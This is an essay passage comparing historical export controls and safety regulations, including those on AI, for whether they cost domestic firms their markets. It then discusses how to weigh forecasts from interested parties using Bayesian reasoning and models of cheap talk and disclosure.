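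The controls affected foreign users unevenly. Anyone determined to use strong encryption could get it, for example by downloading PGP, a free American program that had spread abroad in 1991. Ordinary users mostly kept whatever their software came with, and American browsers came with weak 40-bit keys. The controls were therefore most effective against the people Washington had least reason to watch. They also left weak code in many systems, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it, including against American websites.

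### Armed drones

In 1987 the United States and its main allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles. It also covers drones, and its members normally refuse to export any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Because of the agreement, Washington sold armed drones only to its closest allies, according to The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). China, which had not joined, sold them to almost anyone.

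Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* reports that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of those bought from China. Janes (2020) lists four American partners, Egypt, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among the countries using Chinese models. Researchers at the Mitchell Institute, which argues for looser export rules, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Jordan bought China's CH-4 after Washington refused to sell it drones.

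These figures count countries and don't measure the value of the lost sales. Some of the customers, such as Turkmenistan, could hardly have bought an armed American drone under any rule. Buyers also had alternatives besides China. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) names Israel and Turkey among the other largest exporters. Turkey belongs to the missile agreement, and its best-known drone is light enough to avoid the strictest limit. A country could therefore follow the rules and still sell armed drones, which suggests that American firms lost sales partly because they had no cheap, small armed drone to offer.

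Some buyers were unhappy with the drones they got. Jordan reportedly tried to dispose of its CH-4s a few years later, and Iraq had trouble keeping its own flying. This suggests that some customers might return to American suppliers. Washington began to relax its reading of the agreement in 2020, and in September 2025 the State Department confirmed that it would judge requests for long-range drones as it judges requests for fighter aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense*. The change is too recent to show how many customers will return.

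The control was meant to limit the spread of armed drones, but it largely failed. It may have kept the longest-range models from spreading further, because the Chinese drones of that period mostly carried smaller payloads than the American ones.

### What separates the cases

| Control | Countries that joined | Other suppliers | Market share lost | Delay to the target | Source of the loss figures |
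|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | None | None at first, several by 1840 | Some continental orders, not lasting | Probably large in 1790, slight by 1840 | Machine-makers and a minister who favoured repeal |
| CoCom (computers) | Most of NATO, Japan | Few outside CoCom | Sales to friendly countries, won by allied firms | Probably years | Consultants to an expert panel |
| Pipeline equipment | None willingly | Japan, Western Europe | Almost the whole Soviet market by 1983, little elsewhere | Little or none | Equipment makers |
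| Encryption | Allies, with looser rules | Companies in 35 countries | Unknown, world lead kept | Some for ordinary users, little for others | Industry group and think tank |
| Armed drones | Allies, but not China | China, Israel, Turkey | Buyers in the Middle East and elsewhere, still continuing | Little | Academics (number of buyers) |

The clearest contrast is between the controls on selling computers to the Soviet Union and the sanctions on equipment for its pipeline, because the target and most of the allies were the same. When the allies withheld computers together, the Soviet Union had to rely on copying and smuggling. The allies refused to join the pipeline sanctions, and Japanese and European companies took over the American companies' sales within a couple of years. But the goods also differed, since several countries made pipelayers and turbines, while the leading computers were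 largely American.

The effect of a control also depends on how hard the good is to copy. Encryption spread easily because a programmer could write it from published papers. Continental engineers found textile machines much harder to copy until Britain let mechanics emigrate and manufacturers export machine tools. After that, banning the export of finished machines achieved little. American policy on AI chips has partly avoided that mistake by also restricting the tools used to make them.

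Whether a restriction creates a rival depends on the target's own capacity. Belgium had coal, iron and trained mechanics, so protection from foreign competition could help its machine-makers grow. China could build armed drones largely from technology it already used in commercial ones. The Soviet computer industry was protected for decades but stayed behind.

Judged this way, the chip controls currently look more like CoCom than like the pipeline sanctions. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of some chipmaking machines, the inputs China lacks are hard to copy, and Huawei cannot yet make enough chips. But China has a much stronger manufacturing economy than the Soviet Union had, so the British ban may be a better guide to later decades. It held back foreign spinners while they lacked machines and skills, but had almost no effect once they had both.

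The cases also show that a firm can lose one market and keep its global position, as Caterpillar's case illustrates best. This should reassure Nvidia's shareholders more than American officials, who care mainly about how strong Chinese companies become inside China.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the controls that companies fought over, and companies fight hardest when they are losing sales. Suppose a government imposes 100 controls, and 10 of them cause its firms a lasting loss of market share. Industry publicises 8 of those 10, and historians write about 4 of the other 90. Someone who studies the 12 well-known cases will find lasting losses in two thirds of them, though the true rate is one in ten. The actual proportions are unknown, but four of the five cases above became famous largely through lobbying or legislative debates, as did the satellite rules.

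Other biases can make controls look less harmful than they were. Small suppliers that lose their foreign customers may close without anyone recording why. Industry also sometimes gets controls lifted before they do their full damage. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions after eleven months, and Clinton relaxed export controls on encryption before the worst of the forecast losses were due. American software companies kept their lead, but this is weak evidence that the controls were harmless, because the companies might have lost it if the controls had stayed.

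Successful controls are even harder to notice. If a restriction keeps a country from building a weapon for five years, the benefit leaves no visible evidence like a lost contract, and the officials who know about it may have to keep it secret. Those officials also have reason to exaggerate the benefit, as the Pentagon's unexplained estimate suggests.

Five cases could not show which condition matters most, even with perfect records. Only CoCom's control on computers combined broad allied support, a good that was hard to copy and a target with weak factories, and it also most clearly held its target back. Any of the three conditions could have been decisive, or all of them together. Other factors also affected the outcomes of the remaining cases, such as the strong dollar for Caterpillar and Turkey's cheaper designs for drones.

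A better method is to list every control a government imposed in some period, including forgotten ones, and trace what happened under each. Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 controls on China comes closest to this, because it covers every product category officials restricted in that round, whether or not anyone lobbied about it.

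## The same argument against safety rules

Komatsu could take Caterpillar's Soviet orders in 1982 because American sanctions did not bind a Japanese company. But safety rules often bind foreign rivals too. American exhaust limits, for example, apply to every car sold in the United States, including Japanese ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, cite the economist Copeland's point that such a rule affects domestic and foreign carmakers equally. Domestic carmakers may gain customers if they adapt to it better.

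Other safety rules apply where a company makes its product, wherever it sells it. A limit on factory smoke raises the costs of local factories but not of foreign ones that sell to the same customers. In AI, requiring a licence to sell a model in a country is a product rule, while requiring a licence to train one there is a production rule.

| What the rule covers | Who must comply | How business escapes it | Examples |
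|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | Sellers from the countries that impose it | Buyers turn to other countries' sellers | Controls on AI chips |
| Products sold in a market | Everyone who sells there | Sellers withdraw from that market | Car exhaust limits, EU privacy law |
| Production in a territory | Everyone who produces there | Companies produce elsewhere | Factory pollution limits, licences to train AI models |
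| Use of public money | Whoever accepts the money | Researchers find other funders or foreign partners | US limits on stem-cell funding |

A government can sometimes extend a production rule to imports. The European Union makes heavy industry pay for its carbon emissions, and it designed a border charge so that foreign companies pay the same price on what they sell in the EU, as VoxEU explains. The charge protects European producers at home but not in other markets, where their rivals may pay nothing.

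Even a rule that binds everyone can favour some companies. Suppose compliance costs every company $2 million. That is 0.02% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year and 10% for one that sells $20 million. A European start-up is also likely to depend on European customers from the beginning, whereas an American one can grow at home before it deals with European law.

### Pollution rules

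Companies have warned since the 1970s that environmental laws would drive factories abroad, so economists have had decades to test this claim. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of what happened after rules took effect, excluding forecasts. They found that the rules had a negligible effect on the location of trade and investment compared with market conditions and workforce quality. They also warned that economists lack a very robust way to measure how strict one country's rules are relative to another's, and that the effects could grow if countries' policies diverge.

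The 2017 journal version, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, gives more weight to the losses. In some polluting and energy-intensive industries, rules significantly reduced trade, jobs and productivity in the short run and affected where companies put their plants, though these effects were small compared with general trends in production. The rules also led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains did not cover their costs.

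That last finding counts against the strongest optimistic view, the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter argued in 1991 that environmental rules can make companies more competitive by pushing them into innovations they would otherwise have missed. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for single firms or industries, but at both levels the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

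The EU's carbon market provides evidence for both sides. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers that had to hold emission permits with similar ones that did not, using data from 1996 to 2012. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14% in the market's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable fall in jobs or output, according to Mirova's summary of the study. But governments gave away permits generously in both phases, so the study tested a mild rule.

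The policy then became stricter. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) uses French import and production records to study where firms bought goods covered by the carbon market. The share that came from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points after the market began. Foreign producers did gain sales in this case, which fits the ceding-markets argument's prediction for a production rule without a border charge.

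### Sarbanes-Oxley and the London Stock Exchange

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies listed in the United States prove that they had reliable controls over their accounts. Foreign companies were covered too, but could avoid the law by listing in London instead. In early 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer published *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*, a report they had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey. They warned that without reform New York would lose its place as the world's financial capital within ten years. McKinsey reported that the American share of money raised in new stock offerings in the first ten months of 2006 was barely a third of its 2001 level.

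Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, tested whether foreign companies were avoiding New York. The city's three main exchanges had 894 foreign companies in 1998 and 884 in 2005, about 30% of the world total in both years. London's share rose from 16% to 19%, but the number of foreign companies on its Main Market fell from 466 to 334. All the growth came from AIM, its market for small companies, where the typical company was too small to have listed in New York even in the 1990s.

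The three economists also estimated how a company's characteristics affected its decision to list in New York between 1990 and 2001. They used these estimates to predict how many foreign companies would be listed there after Sarbanes-Oxley, and the actual number was no lower. When they based the prediction on 1997–2001 alone, New York fell short of it in 2004 and 2005, but London fell short by more, which an American law is unlikely to explain.

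Doidge and colleagues found that foreign companies listed in New York were worth more than similar companies that were not, in every year from 1990 to 2005. London listings brought no such premium. They think investors pay more because American law makes it harder for a controlling shareholder to exploit the others. If so, strict rules were part of what made a New York listing valuable. Their data end in 2005 and count companies, so they do not refute McKinsey's figures on the money raised in 2006.

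McKinsey also praised London's "more amenable and collaborative" regulation of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The financial crisis began a few months later. The American insurer AIG had run much of its trade in credit-default swaps, derivatives that insure against default, from London, and the US government had to rescue it in September 2008. American taxpayers therefore still bore losses from some of the business New York had lost. This does not show that Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost, because that law dealt with company accounts. The complaints also continued after the crisis, and *Over-regulated over there* (Kumar, 2012) described the same worry in New York.

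### Stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use other funding, and many other countries had no such limit. To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited the field's main papers from 1998 to 2001, separating American from foreign work. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a biological breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect.

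American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–03, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. Americans who worked with foreign partners also lost less than others.

This strongly supports the claim that research can quickly move elsewhere when one country restricts it. It is weaker evidence of a lasting loss, although some of the recovery depended on laboratories abroad. The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison field, RNA interference. If Americans were unusually strong in that field for other reasons, the method would overstate what they lost in stem cells.

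### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever it is based. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. They estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

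Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google itself removed many of these apps. It was clearing out outdated and low-quality apps in 2018, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison because the law binds developers everywhere, and Google's purge makes their estimate of departures unreliable. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct, though it relies on self-reports. One in seven developers reported removing an app because of the law, and one in eleven reported deciding not to launch one for the same reason.

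Even if the larger estimates are right, they show that the law was costly, not that it shifted the market to foreign developers. The study found fewer apps overall and did not find that foreign developers replaced European ones.

The evidence on investment fits the ceding-markets argument better. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* that the law reduced investment in young technology companies. DCI, a research group, summarised their work as showing 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared European industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that rely on it less, then subtracted the same difference in the United States. By this measure, funding rounds with American investors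 and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries.

That matters because European start-ups depend on American money. Venture capital has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. But a relative decline can exaggerate the loss. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the comparison would count it twice, as a European fall and an American rise. The result does show that a rule can apply to everyone and still burden the home industry most.

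### What opponents of AI laws predicted

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024, OpenAI said the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving. OpenAI was treating the bill as a production rule, while Wiener was treating it as a product rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so neither claim was tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Complying with SB 53 costs a large developer so little that the law's effects will be weak evidence about the predictions for SB 1047.

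The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. Companies can avoid it by staying out of that market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in May 2023 that his company might leave Europe, but took this back within days. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. When sellers stay out, Europeans lose a product, but European developers face somewhat less competition at home.

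In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives European companies more time, but it also means no one can yet measure what those duties cost them.

In Washington, the usual warning is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States, a worry more about losing the technical lead than about losing customers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May, the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters presented as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was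 "determined to overtake us by 2030".

### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Durable lead: a burst of unregulated speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Low drag: safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them brings a real gain in speed.
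3. Net security benefit: being first makes a country safer by more than hasty deployment makes it less safe.

He cites a ranking of chatbots by which answers people prefer as evidence against a durable American lead. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures overstate the convergence, because gaps shrink on any test once the best models approach full marks. They also end in early 2025, and catching up with a leader is easier than passing one. But they show that the American lead was small enough to close quickly, even though American companies had about ten times as much compute.

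His best example of low drag is the American drug regulator. After Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. So a well-staffed regulator can be much faster than a poorly staffed one, but a ten-month wait would still be very long for an AI developer. He also cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision. Companies that took part raised about 15% more money, though the regulator may have picked companies that were already promising.

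Abiri overstates the environmental evidence. He writes that Cohen and Tubb's analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation, but they analysed 103 publications and most often found no significant effect. He is more careful about finance, accepting that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. His evidence supports the claim that governments can write cheap safety rules, but not that they usually do.

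He argues that there is no net security benefit because powerful models spread. If rivals can steal or copy a model within months, a country that rushes to build a dangerous one has also built it for its enemies. He says that the weights of Llama 3, the numbers that make up the model, leaked within days. Meta published those weights itself, and the leak he cites was of the original LLaMA in 2023. The Llama 3 example supports his point about spreading but not about theft. A company that keeps its weights secret may hold its advantage for longer.

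### The case for speed

Abiri also presents the best arguments against his position. One is that democracies should build the most powerful systems first, so that authoritarian governments do not decide how the world uses them. Another is that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how they fail, so a rule that delays those models also delays safety research. He answers that developers still cannot fix known failures in models they can study freely, and that rules can require staged release and testing without stopping research.

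The hardest argument to answer is that a lead in AI could compound. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, argued that a system able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a decisive one, while other developers could use the leader's safety discoveries for free. Abiri replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology did not cause the countries that accepted them to fall behind. Neither technology could improve itself, so these precedents are weak evidence against Bostrom's argument. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the convergence of 2024 will also be a poor guide.

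Without compounding, the cost of a rule depends on whether it causes a single delay or a slower pace. Measure the lead in months of normal progress. Let *L* be the lead today, *d* a one-off delay, *s* the fraction by which rules slow the leader, and *s*′ the fraction by which the rival's own rules slow it. After *T* months the lead is

*L* − *d* − (*s* − *s*′) × *T*

A single one-month test cuts a six-month lead to five months. A rule that slows the leader by 10% uses up the whole six-month lead in five years if the rival has no rules, and in ten years if the rival's rules slow it by 5%. These figures assume that the two sides otherwise advance at the same speed and that the rival does not learn from the leader's products. If the rival does learn from them, slowing the leader slows the rival too, and the lead lasts longer.

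Abiri uses the narrow gap as an argument against racing. People who think rivals will have the same capabilities within a year anyway can see it as a reason to give up a few weeks for testing. But the narrow gap also makes each month of delay matter more to someone who thinks being ahead at the right moment is decisive.

### Limits on Chinese developers

Opponents of AI rules often assume that *s*′ is zero. David Sacks, for instance, complained in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI had hampered American companies, without asking whether China would hamper its own. China had already adopted binding rules on generative AI in July 2023. Companies must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values" before offering a model to the public. The search company Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, a delay that Chinese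 media attributed to the rules.

The burden seems to have fallen since then. Regulators approved 11 companies within a month of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The final rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and cover only services for the public, so developers can train and test models without approval. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The rules also concern political content at least as much as the dangers that Western safety laws address, and a developer can spend months on censorship without making its model harder to misuse.

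China may add to its limits on AI. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation. Companies also restrain themselves in ways the law may not require. In 2026 Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training to limit misuse. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies will always build whatever Americans won't. But a company can reverse a voluntary choice at any time, and others can retrain a model once its weights are public.

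### OpenAI's delayed release

In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after its own safety tests, then released a later model in November. This was a small test of the argument. A company that voluntarily holds back a product has less protection than one that obeys a product rule, because its competitors can keep selling at home as well as abroad. If companies lose customers when they delay products for safety, the loss should be easiest to see in a case like this.

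Comparing how business customers split their spending between OpenAI and its competitors before, during and after the delay would measure its effect better than counting OpenAI's total users. The market is growing, so a company can gain users while losing share. Many business customers can switch to another company's model with small changes to their software, so they would probably leave first. If their spending moved to competitors and then returned in November, the delay cost OpenAI some weeks of sales. If it did not return, the short delay caused a lasting loss.

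The loss was probably small, since OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale and the wait lasted only weeks. It would have been larger if a competitor had released a much better model in the meantime. A law requiring the same tests of every developer selling in the United States would have removed that risk there, but not in countries where the law did not apply.

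## How to reason about a claim from someone who stands to gain

Outsiders mostly cannot see whether OpenAI's business customers left during the delay, though OpenAI can. Officials weighing a restriction usually have the same problem, because those who lose sales know the most about the losses. An interested party is a person or body that stands to gain or lose from a decision it gives evidence on. The satellite makers who complained about ITAR were interested parties, and so was the Pentagon when it put a dollar value on controls it favoured.

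It is a mistake to take a claim at face value when the person making it stands to gain, as a legislator does by repeating an industry's forecast as fact. It is also a mistake to reject the claim because of who makes it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A chipmaker's interest in selling to China explains why it predicts lost markets, but doesn't show that the prediction is false.

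### Arguments and testimony

A speaker's stake in a claim matters more when the listener can't check the claim. Gladstone wanted to repeal the ban on exporting machinery, but that doesn't matter when judging his estimate of how little British machines would save a foreign mill, because anyone can redo the calculation with the prices of machines, transport and duty. The 257 satellite companies that said foreign customers avoided American parts have to be taken on trust, so it matters a great deal that they wanted looser rules.

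Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, explained the difference in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with an example in which a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a sensible listener trusts the geologist far more. But if both present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

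Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night changes nothing. In the same way, once a listener knows the whole argument,

P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

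The speaker's motive then no longer matters, and neither does the speaker's authority. Yudkowsky admits limits to this. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and some steps depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. The listener must also understand the argument, or its details will only sound impressive. An official who knows nothing about chip yields still has to trust somebody, but that can be a government engineer instead of the seller.

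The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely give full technical cases and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. This is a serious problem in lobbying, because the speaker chooses which arguments to present.

Many forecasts mix arguments that readers can check with testimony they have to trust. No matter who funds ITIF, anyone can redo its calculation of lost research and replace the assumption that rivals fill every order. But a company's claim that a customer cancelled because of a licence delay is testimony until the company produces the correspondence.

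### What a predictable statement is worth

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, express the probability of the claim as odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposed control will cost American firms the market. The odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. A chip seller then predicts that the market will be lost. Sellers nearly always say this, so suppose this one would say it 95% of the time if the market were going to be lost and 90% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06, which raises the odds to 0.70 and the probability to about 41%.

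Now suppose that the person who designed the control, and whose reputation depends on it, says that rivals are taking the market. They might say so 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds from 2/3 to 4, a probability of 80%.

| What the official hears | Chance of hearing it if the loss is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
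|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller predicts a loss | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 41% |
| The seller does not predict a loss | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 25% |
| The control's designer admits a loss | 30% | 5% | 6 | 80% |
| The control's designer admits nothing | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 33% |

The seller's silence would change the official's estimate far more than the complaint does. The table also shows why it is a mistake to reject a claim because of its source, which is known as the genetic fallacy. An official who lowers the estimated probability of the loss from 40% to 20% after hearing the seller's prediction has treated the prediction as evidence against the loss, when it is very weak evidence for it.

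These percentages are invented. Ideally, an official would estimate them from past cases by counting how often an industry predicted a loss before controls that caused one and before controls that did not. The calculation does not assume that the seller is lying. People whose jobs depend on sales to China may sincerely expect disaster, but if they would expect it whether or not the controls were harmful, their sincerity does not make their prediction better evidence.

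Hearing the same prediction from more sellers also adds little. If ten sellers each made the prediction independently, with the same ratio of 1.06, the probability would rise from 40% to 53%. But a letter signed by ten members of a trade association is closer to one statement than to ten independent ones.

### True facts chosen to mislead

Companies usually support their predictions by citing lost orders, market shares and surveys, and these facts are often true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks how much to learn from true facts when the speaker chooses which ones to report. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost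 anything, depending on how the speaker chose those flips.

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so it is easy to work out some cases:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before tossing the coin | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 6% |

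A company that names three contracts it lost to a foreign rival could give the same true report, word for word, whether an auditor chose the contracts at random beforehand or its own staff looked through a hundred bids for the worst examples.

The listener should therefore compare the case with the one they would expect from a skilled advocate. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky says that each good point should raise the listener's estimate, and that the estimate should fall sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows that no more points are coming. Another commenter adds that if the whole case is as good as one would expect from evenly balanced evidence, the listener's estimate should end up where it started. If an industry says that a rule has cost it hundreds of orders over ten years but can document only four, its case is weaker than one would expect if the claim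 were true. There might be a good reason for this, such as confidential contracts or incompetent lobbyists.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. People who find an argument annoying usually know their own side's best points, so they have no reason to assume the speaker is hiding more facts in their favour. Caution matters most when someone is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

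### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard economic model of how much a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision can convey. It deals with "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose a company knows how much damage a control will do, a number *θ* that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An official does not know *θ* and must decide how far to relax the control, a number *a* between 0 and 1. The official wants *a* to equal *θ* and loses (*a* − *θ*)². The company wants somewhat more relaxation than the damage justifies, so it loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where its bias *b* is 0.1.

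The company cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the official believed its reports, the company would add 0.1 to the true figure, *θ*. If the official then subtracted 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and so on. The company can credibly say only which of a few ranges *θ* falls in.

Consider two neighbouring ranges that meet at *t*, the lower with length *ℓ* and the upper with length *m*. An official who knows only the range does best to choose its midpoint, which is *t* − *ℓ*/2 for the lower range and *t* + *m*/2 for the upper. When the damage is exactly *t*, the company must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would misreport values just to one side of *t*. It wants *t* + *b*, so that point must lie halfway between the midpoints:

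*t* + (*m* − *ℓ*)/4 = *t* + *b*, so *m* = *ℓ* + 4*b*

With *b* = 0.1, each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *ℓ*, two ranges fill the scale when *ℓ* + (*ℓ* + 0.4) = 1, which gives *ℓ* = 0.3. The company says "small" when the damage is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above, and the official responds with 0.15 or 0.65. Three ranges would need *ℓ* + (*ℓ* + 0.4) + (*ℓ* + 0.8) = 1, which makes *ℓ* negative, so the company can use at most two messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing.

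Two messages still reduce the official's average loss to 0.031, from 0.083 with no message. But in this model the official learns no more from a precise forecast than from a vague one. If the company says the damage will be 0.72, the official learns only that it is probably above 0.3.

The bias hurts the company too. Its own average loss is 0.041, but would be 0.01 if the official knew the truth. An honest company therefore gains from being able to prove what it says. A company that wants the control lifted regardless of the damage can't convey anything by talk alone. Wolitzky (2024) includes this case in *Cheap Talk* among those where every equilibrium is uninformative.

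Real speakers often reveal more than the theory predicts, as in the laboratory experiments cited in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, most language models given the speaker's role stated the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Professional lobbyists expect officials to discount what they say, so they probably behave more like the speaker in the theory.

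Concern for reputation is a limited safeguard. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found that experts who want to look accurate can still credibly convey only part of what they know.

### Facts that companies can prove

Many facts about lost sales are not cheap talk, because a company can show its order books. Economists model this case by assuming that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such models from models of cheap talk.

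Suppose a company has lost 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its sales, each equally likely, and wants the official to think the loss is large. A company that lost 40% shows its books. If the official then assumed that a silent company had lost 20%, the average of the other three figures, a company that lost 30% would show its books too. That lowers the average for silent companies to 15%, so a company that lost 20% also shows its books. Only a company that lost 10% has nothing to gain by doing so, so a sceptical official should assume that a silent company lost 10%.

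Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this reasoning leads a decision-maker to the truth. One interested party is enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the party wants. A less capable decision-maker can still reach the truth when parties compete, if their interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a related result from the same work, that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

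Disputes over technology controls often fail these conditions. A company can prove that it lost an order last year, but it cannot prove what its market share would have been without the rule, or what it will be in 2030. Its claims about those questions are cheap talk. Vaccari (2023) points out that decision-makers can always choose correctly by relying on two well-informed opponents if misreporting is burdensome enough to deter them, but that it often isn't.

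Silence is also hard to interpret if the official doesn't know whether the company has the facts. Nvidia must know what it has sold to each distributor, so a refusal to say would be informative. But it may not know where the distributors' customers took the chips.

There may be no party with the opposite interest. Intelligence agencies might want officials to know that Chinese buyers can't replace American chips, but they often can't publish what they know. Nvidia gains if Washington thinks Huawei is strong, and Huawei gains if its customers do, so the two rivals can exaggerate in the same direction. In the model in *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. If Nvidia and Huawei agree that Huawei is catching up, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

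### Paid advocates

The models above assume the speaker already has the information, but somebody has to collect it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a decision-maker may do better to hire two advocates than one neutral investigator.

Suppose an official can relax a control, leave it alone or tighten it, and can base an investigator's pay only on the final decision. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when the evidence justifies a change has a reason to stop after finding evidence for relaxing the control, because evidence for tightening it would cancel the first finding and lose the bonus. Two advocates, one for relaxing the control and one for tightening it, both keep looking, because each can move the decision a step in their preferred direction by finding evidence, whatever the other finds.

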